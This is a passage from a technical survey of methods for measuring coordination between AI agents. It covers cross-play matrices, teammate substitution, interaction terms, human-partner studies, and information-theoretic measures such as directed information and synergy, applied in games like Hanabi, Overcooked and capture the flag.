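In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted unit tests to language models. They chose 66 difficult moments from Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and two chase games, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. One tests whether the model understands the state of the game, another whether it can infer what its partner intends or needs, and the third whether it can choose the best next action for the team. Asking all three helps show whether a bad choice comes from misreading the game or misunderstanding the partner.

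The models did best on questions about the state of the game, worse on the partner's intentions and worst on the next action, where some scored below random guessing. The best model was GPT-4-turbo, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Even a model that answers correctly might not act on its answer during a game.

Newer studies stage situations inside the game. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) puts four language-model agents in a cooking game and gives them all the same cooperative instructions. Some also receive a hidden persona that turns them into trolls. The setup resembles the Overcooked tests with an idle or random partner, except that the agents can also talk to each other.

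Changing what an agent has seen is easier with language models, because researchers can save and reuse the text that serves as the agent's memory. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for 38,400 decisions in two-player games. The experiment keeps an agent's instructions and earlier conversation, then inserts one of two standard messages from its partner, one appealing to mutual benefit and the other putting the partner's own interests first.

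The main difficulty is that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in Werewolf, a game of hidden teams. The two werewolves know each other, but the five villagers don't know who is on their side. Each day the players talk and vote someone out, and each night the werewolves choose a victim.

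The researchers played 30 games and saved the state at the start of each day. They then replayed each day with one player's messages reworded. In one experiment they made the language simpler or more elaborate, and in another they changed how polite it was. Automatic checks compared each new version with the original to make sure the meaning was the same. They also replayed each day without any rewording, for a total of 4,335 replays.

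In the control replays, which had no rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original game. With simpler language, about 16.3% differed. Without the control replays, a researcher might have attributed all of those changed votes to the wording. The difference was 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.8, so the simpler language may have had no effect.

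Simpler language and more elaborate language each changed about 4 points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but neither difference remained statistically significant after Li and colleagues corrected for their 15 comparisons. The wording also had no detectable effect on how much the other players trusted the speaker.

Counterfactual policy divergence avoids this noise because it compares an agent's probabilities directly, while Li and colleagues compared the choices agents happened to make. Their experiment also tests whether agents respond to style, which is different from teamwork. To measure teamwork, a researcher could change the content of a message, such as by removing a villager's warning about a werewolf. If the other villagers relied on the warning, their votes should change more than they do in the control replays.

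## Replacing, removing and mixing teammates

Moving a teammate in an agent's view can reveal whether the agent reacts to it, but not how much the teammate contributes. To measure that, researchers replace the teammate with another player and compare the team's results. Only part of the difference reflects teamwork, because losing a good player usually hurts a team even if its members never cooperated, and the new player may be weaker or have different habits.

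### Choosing a substitute

Each kind of substitute answers a different question.

| Substitute | Question | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | How well does the other agent do without help? | An idle player can still block a path or distract an opponent |
| Random agent | How much does a trained teammate add, through skill and teamwork combined? | Random moves can help or do damage |
| Scripted agent | Can the agent work with one known style of play? | The script may include conventions |
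| Agent from another training run | Does the team depend on habits that only agents trained together share? | Separate runs may learn the same habits |
| Human | Can the agent work with people? | People vary in skill and adapt to the agent |

Removing a teammate is similar to making it idle, but it can change the game more. In football, two opponents can both close in on a lone player, whereas an idle teammate might still occupy one of them.

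Scripts range from a hunter that swings back and forth like a pendulum to a complete strategy, though even a complete strategy is not necessarily a neutral partner. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes SmartBot, a program for the card game Hanabi that works out its own cards by assuming that everyone else plays as it does. If a partner plays differently, SmartBot can conclude that one of its cards has no possible value. A low score with SmartBot may therefore reflect the script's false assumption rather than a fault in the agent.

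A swap can also change an agent's role. An agent that has only cooked while its partner served may fail as a server with any partner. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) avoids confusing this problem with difficulty adapting to a new partner by testing an agent in both roles with 12 unfamiliar partners. It runs five episodes with each partner in each role, or 120 in total.

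### The interaction term

The interaction term separates what two agents achieve together from what each adds on its own. It compares four teams: the trained pair, each trained agent with a random partner, and two random agents. If the trained agents, a and b, had no effect on each other, each would add a fixed amount to the result of a random team:

- what a adds = result(a, random) − result(random, random)
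- what b adds = result(random, b) − result(random, random)

Adding both amounts to result(random, random) gives a predicted result of result(a, random) + result(random, b) − result(random, random). The interaction term is the pair's actual result minus this prediction:

interaction = result(a, b) − result(a, random) − result(random, b) + result(random, random)

Suppose two random hunters catch 0.02 prey per step, and a trained hunter and a random partner catch 0.05. If two trained hunters catch 0.08, the interaction term is 0.08 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0. Replacing either trained hunter with a random one would lower the catch by 0.03 prey per step, but a trained hunter adds that much whether its partner is trained or random. If the trained pair catches 0.11, the term is 0.03, so the two catch more together than their separate contributions predict. Atif and colleagues used this calculation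 to test whether their predators gained from hunting together.

Unlike the identical teammates in MacAlpine and Stone's skill scores, a random partner has no strategy to share.

The calculation works only on a scale where separate contributions add up. In the example that gave zero, the trained pair needs an average of 12.5 steps per capture, each mixed pair needs 20, and the random pair needs 50. With these times, the formula predicts that the trained pair will need 20 + 20 − 50 = −10 steps, which is impossible. Win rates have a similar problem near 100%, because they cannot go higher. If each trained agent wins 90% of its matches with a random partner and two random agents win 50%, the predicted win rate for the trained pair is 90 + 90 − 50 = 130%, so its interaction term has to be negative.

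Agents can also produce a positive interaction term without adjusting to each other. Suppose a door opens only if both agents press a button at the same moment. Two trained agents always press, so they open it every time. A random agent presses half the time, so a trained agent with a random partner succeeds 50% of the time and two random agents succeed 25% of the time. The interaction term is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, although neither trained agent looks at the other.

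The term can also miss real teamwork. An adaptable hunter may learn to cut off whatever escape route its partner leaves open, even if the partner moves at random. If this raises each trained hunter's result with a random partner from 0.05 to 0.07, and the trained pair still catches 0.11, the term falls from 0.03 to −0.01. The agents have become better teammates, but the term falls because the formula subtracts the two results that improved.

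A result can be hard to interpret if no teammate is replaced. Jaderberg and colleagues removed the opponents from capture the flag and let pairs of identical agents collect flags in unfamiliar mazes. Pairs of their main agent averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for a version without the second, more slowly updating network. The researchers treated this as a test of cooperation, but an agent that finds its way around faster would also collect more flags. Running the same agents with an idle partner would help separate cooperation from navigation.

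### Cross-play

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Researchers use it mainly to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. In the original version of the problem, the designers of both agents agree on a training method but nothing else.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together can settle on any 1-point lever and score 1 every time. If two agents from separate runs each settled on one of the nine at random, they match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it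 is the only one that stands out.

A cross-play matrix has a row and a column for every training run, and each cell gives the average score when the row's run is paired with the column's run. In this example, run A has settled on lever 2, while runs B and C have settled on lever 5.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 1. The other six cells average 0.33, so the gap between self-play and cross-play is 0.67. B and C work perfectly together, so a researcher who trained only those two would have found no gap.

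Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method, randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game for each player. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls the same 1-point lever then matches its partner only one time in nine, so it learns to pull the 0.9-point lever. In Hanabi, the interchangeable parts are the card colours. Players cannot see their own cards, so they give each other hints about colour or number. The team scores up to 25 points by playing the cards in order.

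The researchers trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods. The agents had different random seeds and, in many cases, different network designs. The base method was SAD, then one of the strongest for self-play. One variant also trained agents to predict whether each card was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
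| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Hu and colleagues traced some of the failures to private codes. One SAD agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

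A single poor partner can lower a group's average score. When Hu and colleagues removed the worst agent from the group trained with SAD and Other-Play, the average cross-play score rose from 15.32 to 18.28.

Larger teams can mix familiar and unfamiliar players. A three-player team may contain two copies of one agent and a stranger, or three strangers. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that three strangers is the harder test, with Other-Play agents scoring 17.36 in Hanabi, down from 23.98 in self-play. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to Overcooked teams of up to five, where a group of agents has to coordinate with unfamiliar collaborators as well as among its own members.

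### What a loss can mean

A team may do much worse after a swap because its members had adjusted closely to each other, or because they shared a convention that the new player doesn't know. If the score stays the same, the agents may be adaptable, or they may never have cooperated. A further test can distinguish between these explanations.

| Loss after the swap | Possible explanation | Further test and expected result |
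|---|---|---|
| Large | Close teamwork | Force the usual partner to make an unexpected move: the agent adjusts and the team recovers |
| Large | Brittle convention | Force the same move: the agent carries on as if its partner had followed the habit |
| None | Adaptable teamwork | Use partners with different styles, then hide them from view: the agent changes its play to suit each one, and the score drops when it cannot see them |
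| None | No teamwork | Run the same test: the agent plays the same way throughout, and the score does not drop |

Forcing a partner to make an unexpected move works because it changes only what the partner does, while the partner and its skill stay the same. The move should be one that a cooperative agent could reasonably handle, since no teammate can make up for every mistake.

Another option, when the score drops sharply with a new partner, is to let the new pair keep playing. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) studies agents that get time to adapt to a new partner. If the pair's score recovers over several games, the agents can at least learn a new convention. This test isn't suitable for agents that neither learn nor remember anything between games.

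A large loss may also have nothing to do with teamwork if the substitute is a poor player. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by dropping every version of their training program whose agents did badly even with their own training partners, which removed 11 of 22 versions.

Ideally, different teams of engineers would each write their own version of a training method, and researchers would pair the resulting agents. In practice, researchers usually run one program several times with different random seeds. Wolski and colleagues also tested this shortcut. They varied details that separate teams might choose differently, such as the number of network layers, and trained eight agents with each version. In the cooperative card game Yokai, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other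 versions. The shortcut therefore worked well for this game and training method, Other-Play, but the researchers did not test others.

### When separate runs learn the same convention

Agents that do well with partners from other runs may still be unable to adapt, because the agents from all the runs may have learned to play the same way. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) give an example from two-player Hanabi in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They tested agents with partners from other runs of the same method and with two kinds of outside partner. These were human-trained bots, which learned from records of people's games, and a convention bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows a published set of human conventions.

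| Agent | Self-play | Other runs | Human-trained bots | Convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO (a standard learning method) | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a strong bonus for varied actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied as text | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
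| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

IPPO with the bonus lost almost no points when paired with partners from other runs, but it lost nearly 13 points with the human-trained bots and 20 with the convention bot. The agents from separate runs were evidently compatible with each other but did not adapt well to other kinds of partners. Chirra and colleagues therefore regard high cross-play scores between runs as necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination.

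Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, wrote the programs in the table. Each agent had up to two hours to write a Hanabi-playing program and improve it by testing it with copies of itself. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the written conventions raised its programs' score with the convention bot from 14.87 to 20.25, but did not raise their score with the human-trained bots. Since the main change was the information about conventions, most of the original loss with the convention bot probably came from not knowing them rather than from a lack of playing skill.

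The last row shows why the substitute's skill matters. Two copies of the convention bot score 21.05 together, so replacing one of them with the guided network raised the score. A researcher who looked only for a drop in score might conclude that the two copies had no teamwork, although they follow an elaborate shared code.

Coding agents also did well on a harder version of Overcooked that includes two kitchens where partners have to establish a convention during play. In the simpler kitchen, agents trained by self-play scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 and 172. The need to establish a convention during play makes a fixed habit a less likely explanation for this result. Claude Opus 5's programs did less well in the other kitchen, where their score fell from 209 to 120.

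Programs written by the same language model are not fully independent, since the model may use the same ideas in every run. Programs written by different models also worked well together, but those models may have learned from similar text. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models remembered the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of its six kitchens, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores. Shared general knowledge might explain them, though people also rely on such knowledge when they work with strangers.

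Other researchers choose partners that were not designed to work with unfamiliar teammates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that agents with the same design may share hidden assumptions, so it also pairs each test agent with 40 agents from four ordinary self-play methods. This makes a shared convention less likely, but a low score may reflect the partners' rigidity as much as the test agent's.

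### Human partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether self-play agents could cook with people in five Overcooked kitchens. They built simulated people by training networks to imitate the players in recorded human games. The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse when paired with a simulated person.

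Part of that drop was unavoidable, because the simulated person played less well than a trained agent. The researchers trained another agent directly with that simulated person to estimate the best score possible with this partner. The self-play agents scored well below that estimate. The same control would help with any weak substitute, since it separates the drop caused by having a weaker partner from the drop caused by failing to work with it.

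Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with one type of agent. Agents that had trained with a different simulated person scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best self-play agents in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot.

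The differences between agents were smaller with real people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' habits and adjusted to them. In a cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents always left by the same route even if someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. A good score with a human partner may therefore come from the human adapting to the agent. A simulated partner that cannot adapt is less realistic, but it makes the agent's contribution easier to see.

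In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed, so cross-play with such similar partners poorly predicted its score with people.

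Recent studies often use several kinds of partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests Overcooked agents with each other, with simulated people and with 73 human participants. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds partners trained by other methods. It also counts how often players block each other per delivery, to detect poor coordination even when the team scores well.

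It is still uncertain whether agents that do best in cross-play also do best with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that researchers rarely test this directly, and describes a plan to do so with 100 participants. Each participant will play alone and with four types of agent, so the analysis can account for differences in individual skill.

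### Mixed teams in capture the flag

In Jaderberg and colleagues' 2018 capture-the-flag study, 40 people played tournaments with and against trained agents in randomly chosen teams. Players did not know whether their partners were human and could not communicate with each other. Teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat teams of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning against them.

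The researchers took this as a sign that their agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people. But individual skill alone could produce the same pattern. In the study's Elo model, a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. Two equally matched pairs of agents have even odds of winning. Replacing one agent with a human reduces that pair's odds to 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If ratings add up, replacing the second agent with an equally skilled human divides the odds by 19 again, to 1 to 361. Two humans would then win about 0.3% of their matches against two agents, which would probably mean no wins in a small tournament, even if neither team cooperated.

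Carroll and colleagues cautioned that mixed teams of people and agents in capture the flag and Dota 2 may have succeeded because the agents were so strong individually. A fairer test would also pair people with equally skilled agents that ignore their teammates. If people won more often with the normal agents, individual skill alone could not explain the difference.

The human players may also have had little chance to develop teamwork in the tournament, since partners were strangers and could not talk. In a separate test, two professional game testers played together and could talk freely. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, they could beat the agents consistently by studying the agents' usual routes and coordinating captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed every game, they won 25% of the time. Their planning evidently helped on the fixed map, but they were also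 professionals and had more practice than the tournament players. Repeating the matches without letting them talk would give a better estimate of how much communication helped.

For the study published in *Science*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) also trained *Capture the Flag* agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, similar to human reaction times. They report that strong human players won only 21% of their games against these agents. Fast reactions therefore don't explain all of the agents' advantage, but other individual skills might.

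### What partners' ratings can establish

Participants in the capture-the-flag tournament rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. They did not know which partners were agents, so prejudice for or against AI is unlikely to explain the ratings. But people may describe a partner as collaborative just because the partner helps them win, and these agents won a lot.

A team's score can also diverge from people's ratings of the teamwork. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played Hanabi with two agents from a pool of eight. After four games with an agent, they rated the teamwork, including whether they understood the agent's intentions and found it predictable. The correlation between the team's score and this rating was 0.35, so the score accounted for about 12%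 of the variation. Without an agent that played at random, which people disliked, the correlation fell to 0.20, and the score accounted for about 4%.

Cross-play was no better at predicting people's ratings, since an agent's average score with unrelated AI partners did not significantly predict its rating once the random agent was left out. An Other-Play agent averaged 16.4 points with such partners and SmartBot only 10.4, but people rated the two similarly. Siu and colleagues recount that a 2021 Hanabi study had already found that people rated an Other-Play agent poorly despite its high scores with other AI agents. In the 2025 study, agents trained with Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings, so people do not dislike learned agents in general. With only eight agents, however, one unusual agent can strongly affect these comparisons.

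People seemed to react badly to visible blunders. They could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable. A partner that occasionally makes such mistakes can still help the team to a good score.

In other settings, scores and ratings agree better. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played Overcooked with three agents. The agent with the highest team scores was also rated higher for fluency and trust than one of the other two. Scores and ratings might agree better in Overcooked than in Hanabi because people can watch their partner move around the kitchen, rather than having to infer its intentions from a few hints. However, the two studies also used different agents and questions.

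Studies word their rating questions differently, which makes the ratings hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) addresses this with standard questionnaires for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. It tested them on 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

People's ratings of a partner are good evidence of whether they understand and trust it, which affects whether they will want to work with it again. Ratings are weaker evidence of coordination, because people cannot see why an agent acted as it did. They may think an agent is cooperative when it wins while ignoring its teammate, or erratic when it adjusts to its teammate through unfamiliar hints. Asking people to rate a skilled agent that ignores its teammates would show how high a rating an agent can earn by skill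 alone.

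## Testing whether agents' actions depend on each other

Suppose two agents chase the same prey across an open field. Whenever the prey turns left, both agents turn left, so their paths match closely. Each would have run the same way without the other. The prey is a common cause, meaning something that affects both agents and makes their actions match even though neither responds to the other.

Researchers usually deal with this by comparing moves within the same situation. They can also take the agents' histories into account, or make one hunter move independently of the prey. Without using statistics, they can trace which agent's action made another's possible.

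### Allowing for what agents see

Tessera and colleagues included two measures of dependence in their audit of 37 game scenarios. The first, action coupling, is the share of the uncertainty about agent j's action that agent i's action removes at the same moment, given what both agents currently observe:

action coupling = I(A_i; A_j | O_i, O_j) / E(A_j | O_i, O_j)

As in the memory measure, A is an action, O an observation, I mutual information and E entropy.

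Suppose two hunters have cornered a prey between two exits. Each hunter takes either exit half the time, so the uncertainty about its choice is 1 bit. If they take different exits 90% of the time, knowing one hunter's choice reduces the uncertainty about the other's to 0.47 bits. The coupling is the size of that reduction, 0.53 bits. Two hunters that each run straight at the prey have zero coupling, because each one's move can already be predicted from its view of the prey.

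Action coupling misses the simplest way for two hunters to split up, where one always goes left and the other always goes right. Each hunter's action is already certain, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

As with private information flow, the exact value is always zero for agents that have no memory and act separately, because once both observations are fixed, each agent's action depends only on its own random draw. Only agents that remember something, such as which of them was nearer the left exit a moment ago, can have actions that truly depend on each other.

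### Allowing for the past

A hunter may respond to what its partner did several steps earlier. The audit's second measure, directed action information, covers such delays. It is the share of the uncertainty about agent j's next action that agent i's past removes, after allowing for j's own past:

directed information from i to j = average of I(past_i; A_j | past_j) / average of E(A_j | past_j)

An agent's past is everything it observed and did before the current step. Both averages cover all the steps of an episode. If j's own past makes left and right equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If adding i's past makes one direction 80% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits, so the directed information is 0.28 bits.

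The formula leaves out what j observes at the current step, so a common cause can still raise the result. Suppose hunter i spots the prey behind a wall one step before hunter j does. When j sees the prey and runs at it, i's past helps predict j's move, even though j paid no attention to i.

The measure can also understate how much agent j responds to its partner. If j has watched its partner walk left for ten steps, j's own past already includes that information, so the partner's past adds little.

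One of the audit's games can be used to check the measure because the dependence between its agents is known. A speaker that cannot move sees the goal and sends messages to a listener, which has no other way to learn where to go. Directed information rose above 0.15 in this game, the highest of the three games in its set, but was still far below 1 despite the listener's complete reliance on the speaker for the goal.

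The table gives the number of scenarios in which each measure exceeded the average from shuffled data.

| Games | Action coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
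| Total | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Ten scenarios had directed information without action coupling. Hanabi could show only directed information, because its players take turns. Tessera and colleagues suggest that fighting on the newer SMAX maps depends more on where units move over time than on simultaneous actions. They attribute the opposite pattern in Overcooked V1 to rigid habits about who stands where.

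The Overcooked V1 result is weaker than "5 of 5" suggests. Action coupling was only 0.01 to 0.02, so knowing one agent's action removed at most about 2% of the uncertainty about its teammate's action. Measured coupling was just as high for agents without memory as for agents with it, although the exact value for agents without memory is zero. The calculation probably didn't fully account for what the agents saw, and the shuffled data may not reveal that error here either.

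The low threshold was even easier to pass because a scenario counted as passing if any agent exceeded it in any of up to four training set-ups. If the agents' actions did not really depend on each other, but each of four set-ups still had an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one would pass 94% of the time.

Directed information varied with the type of agent as well as the game. In a MaBrax task where four agents control a four-legged robot, it was 0.50 for agents without memory and 0.04 for agents with memory, both trained with the same algorithm. Some of the gap may arise because the researchers summarised the past using a short window of recent steps for agents without memory and the network's memory for agents with it. Also, if the legs moved in a regular rhythm, one leg's movements could be predicted well from another's even if each leg only repeated its own cycle.

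### Taking the prey out of the explanation

By changing what one agent does in an experiment, researchers can account for common causes missing from their records. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, with teams of three predators chasing one prey. The prey's maximum acceleration was 33% higher than a predator's and its top speed was 25% higher, so a lone predator would rarely catch it. All three predators earned a reward whenever any of them touched the prey.

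They compared three kinds of predator:

- Chasers accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored each other.
- Spring predators also headed for the prey, but simulated springs between them affected their movements.
- Learned predators trained with MADDPG, an algorithm that uses every agent's state and actions to estimate future reward during training.

To measure influence, the researchers used convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology. It assumes that if predator A influences predator B, B's path will contain traces of A's. The researcher takes a short stretch of B's path, finds other moments when B moved in nearly the same way, and uses A's positions at those moments to estimate where A was during the original stretch. If the estimates are accurate and improve with a longer record, this counts as evidence that A influenced B. The direction is easy to get backwards because the researcher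 predicts the cause from its effect.

A shared prey can mislead this method too, since it leaves traces in both predators' paths. During testing, Barton and colleagues therefore made one predator stop chasing the prey and move like a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another). If the other two predators' paths still contained traces of its motion, they were probably responding to it.

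| Predators | Mean reward per episode (log-scaled) | Standard deviation | Influence of the pendulum predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | 0.66 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 | Strong |
| Learned | 13.70 | 2.57 | Slight, too weak for a firm conclusion |

The learned predators had by far the highest reward, but their results on this test were much like the chasers'. The spring predators influenced each other strongly but had a much lower reward than the learned predators.

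The pendulum predator might still have affected the others indirectly, if the prey dodged it and the others followed the prey. But the chasers would have shown the same indirect effect, and their result was close to zero, so it was probably unimportant.

A larger concern is that the pendulum predator was an unusual teammate. Learned predators that cooperate with a teammate closing in on the prey may have good reason to ignore one that swings aimlessly. The spring predators show that the method can detect a constant link, but real teamwork may consist of a few brief adjustments that are much harder to detect.

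The sample was also small, with ten test episodes for each kind of predator. These episodes differed in their starting positions, but not in how the predators had been trained. Each lasted 2,000 steps, 80 times as long as a training episode. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a team can score highly with little detectable influence between its members, but weaker evidence that these predators never cooperated.

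### Information that only the pair provides

Partial information decomposition divides dependence into types, whereas the measures so far treat it as a single quantity. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that researchers should use this decomposition as the standard for any claim that a team is more than the sum of its parts.

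Let X1 and X2 be two agents' actions and Y an outcome. The information that the actions carry about the outcome has four parts:

I(X1, X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic

The redundant part is the information about Y that either action provides alone. Each unique part comes from only one action, and the synergistic part comes only from the two together. Mutual information gives three equations for these four unknowns, so the researcher has to add a rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y).

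The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a prey has two escape routes, and two hunters catch it only if they block different ones. Each hunter tosses a coin to choose a route. One hunter's choice alone provides zero bits of information about the outcome, because the chance of a catch is still 50%. Both choices together determine the outcome, so they provide 1 bit. That bit is all synergy, since the redundant and unique parts are zero.

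The synergy here comes from the rules of the hunt, not from teamwork, because each hunter is tossing a coin. If the hunters learned to block different routes every time, they would always catch the prey. The synergy would then fall to zero despite their perfect teamwork, because the outcome would have no uncertainty left to explain.

### Language models guessing a total

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in how groups behave over time. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

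Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 74. If they all guess 7, the total is 70. If they all then guess 8, it is 80. Agents that follow the same rule can alternate between these totals indefinitely. To reach 74, they have to guess different numbers from each other, for example six 7s and four 8s.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each also received a character with a job and a personality. In the third condition, agents received personas and an added instruction to think about what the others might guess and adapt to complement them.

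One test measured synergy between pairs, using two agents' current guesses to predict both of their next guesses. Another looked at the whole group. If V is the group's error (the total minus the target) and X_k is agent k's guess, the score is:

group score = I(V now; V next) − sum over agents of I(X_k now; V next)

A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions added together. If several agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times, so a negative score does not rule out synergy. Another test checked whether three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error.

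| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group score above zero (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next group error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Telling agents to think about each other made their guesses much more informative about the group's next error. It did not make pairwise synergy more common, and success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both tended to do better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and make different contributions.

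The evidence for synergy is stronger for the groups collectively than for any one group. For the group score, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% or so expected by chance. Combining all the groups' p-values gave a highly significant result, but this cannot identify which groups had synergy.

### Synergy between agents that ignore each other

The pairwise test can also find synergy between unrelated agents. Suppose two such agents each repeat their last guess, which is equally likely to be high or low. Their current guesses carry 2 bits about their next pair of guesses, 1 bit from each agent. The rule that takes the smaller value counts 1 bit as redundant, even though the agents share no information. The equation then balances only if the other bit counts as synergy. Riedl's main analysis uses a different rule, which gives the same answer here.

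Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the smaller-value rule can find redundancy between unrelated sources, and say that no rule is best for every purpose. The researcher also has to choose the parts, the outcome and the timescale, and these choices can change the result.

Good controls are therefore essential. One of Riedl's shuffles kept rounds together in pairs and rearranged the pairs. This broke about half of the links between consecutive rounds, including those within each agent's own guesses, so an agent with steady habits could raise the real value above the shuffled one without help from a teammate.

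Riedl used a stricter control that subtracted the behaviour of a simulated agent searching alone by repeatedly halving the remaining range. When guesses were sorted into three levels instead of two, only the groups told to think about others had significant pairwise synergy under this control (p = 0.025). Under a simpler control that removed steady trends over time, all the other groups had significant synergy, but these groups did not (p = 0.99). Because the two controls gave opposite results, it is unclear which groups had more synergy.

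Short records also worsen the upward bias in estimates of mutual information. For quantities with r and c possible values and a record of N rounds, the average false mutual information is roughly:

bias = (r − 1) × (c − 1) / (2 × N × ln 2) bits

Two unrelated yes-or-no records of 50 rounds will seem to share about 0.014 bits of information. Three agents' yes-or-no guesses form eight patterns, so over 50 rounds they will seem to share about 0.10 bits with an unrelated yes-or-no outcome. Riedl used corrections for this upward bias and sorted the guesses into a few levels to reduce it. However, the bias is larger in shorter records, and successful groups tended to have these because a game ended as soon as a group succeeded. About 23% of groups did not reach the tenth round.

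Other language models gave mixed results. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents solved between 5.5% and 14% of their games, depending on the condition. For three stronger models, the range was 51% to 75%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest overall success rate, but the test of its group score found no significant effect (combined p = 0.66). A different test found an effect in two of the three conditions. All of this evidence comes from one guessing game and from models released by 2025.

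### When one agent supplies what another needs

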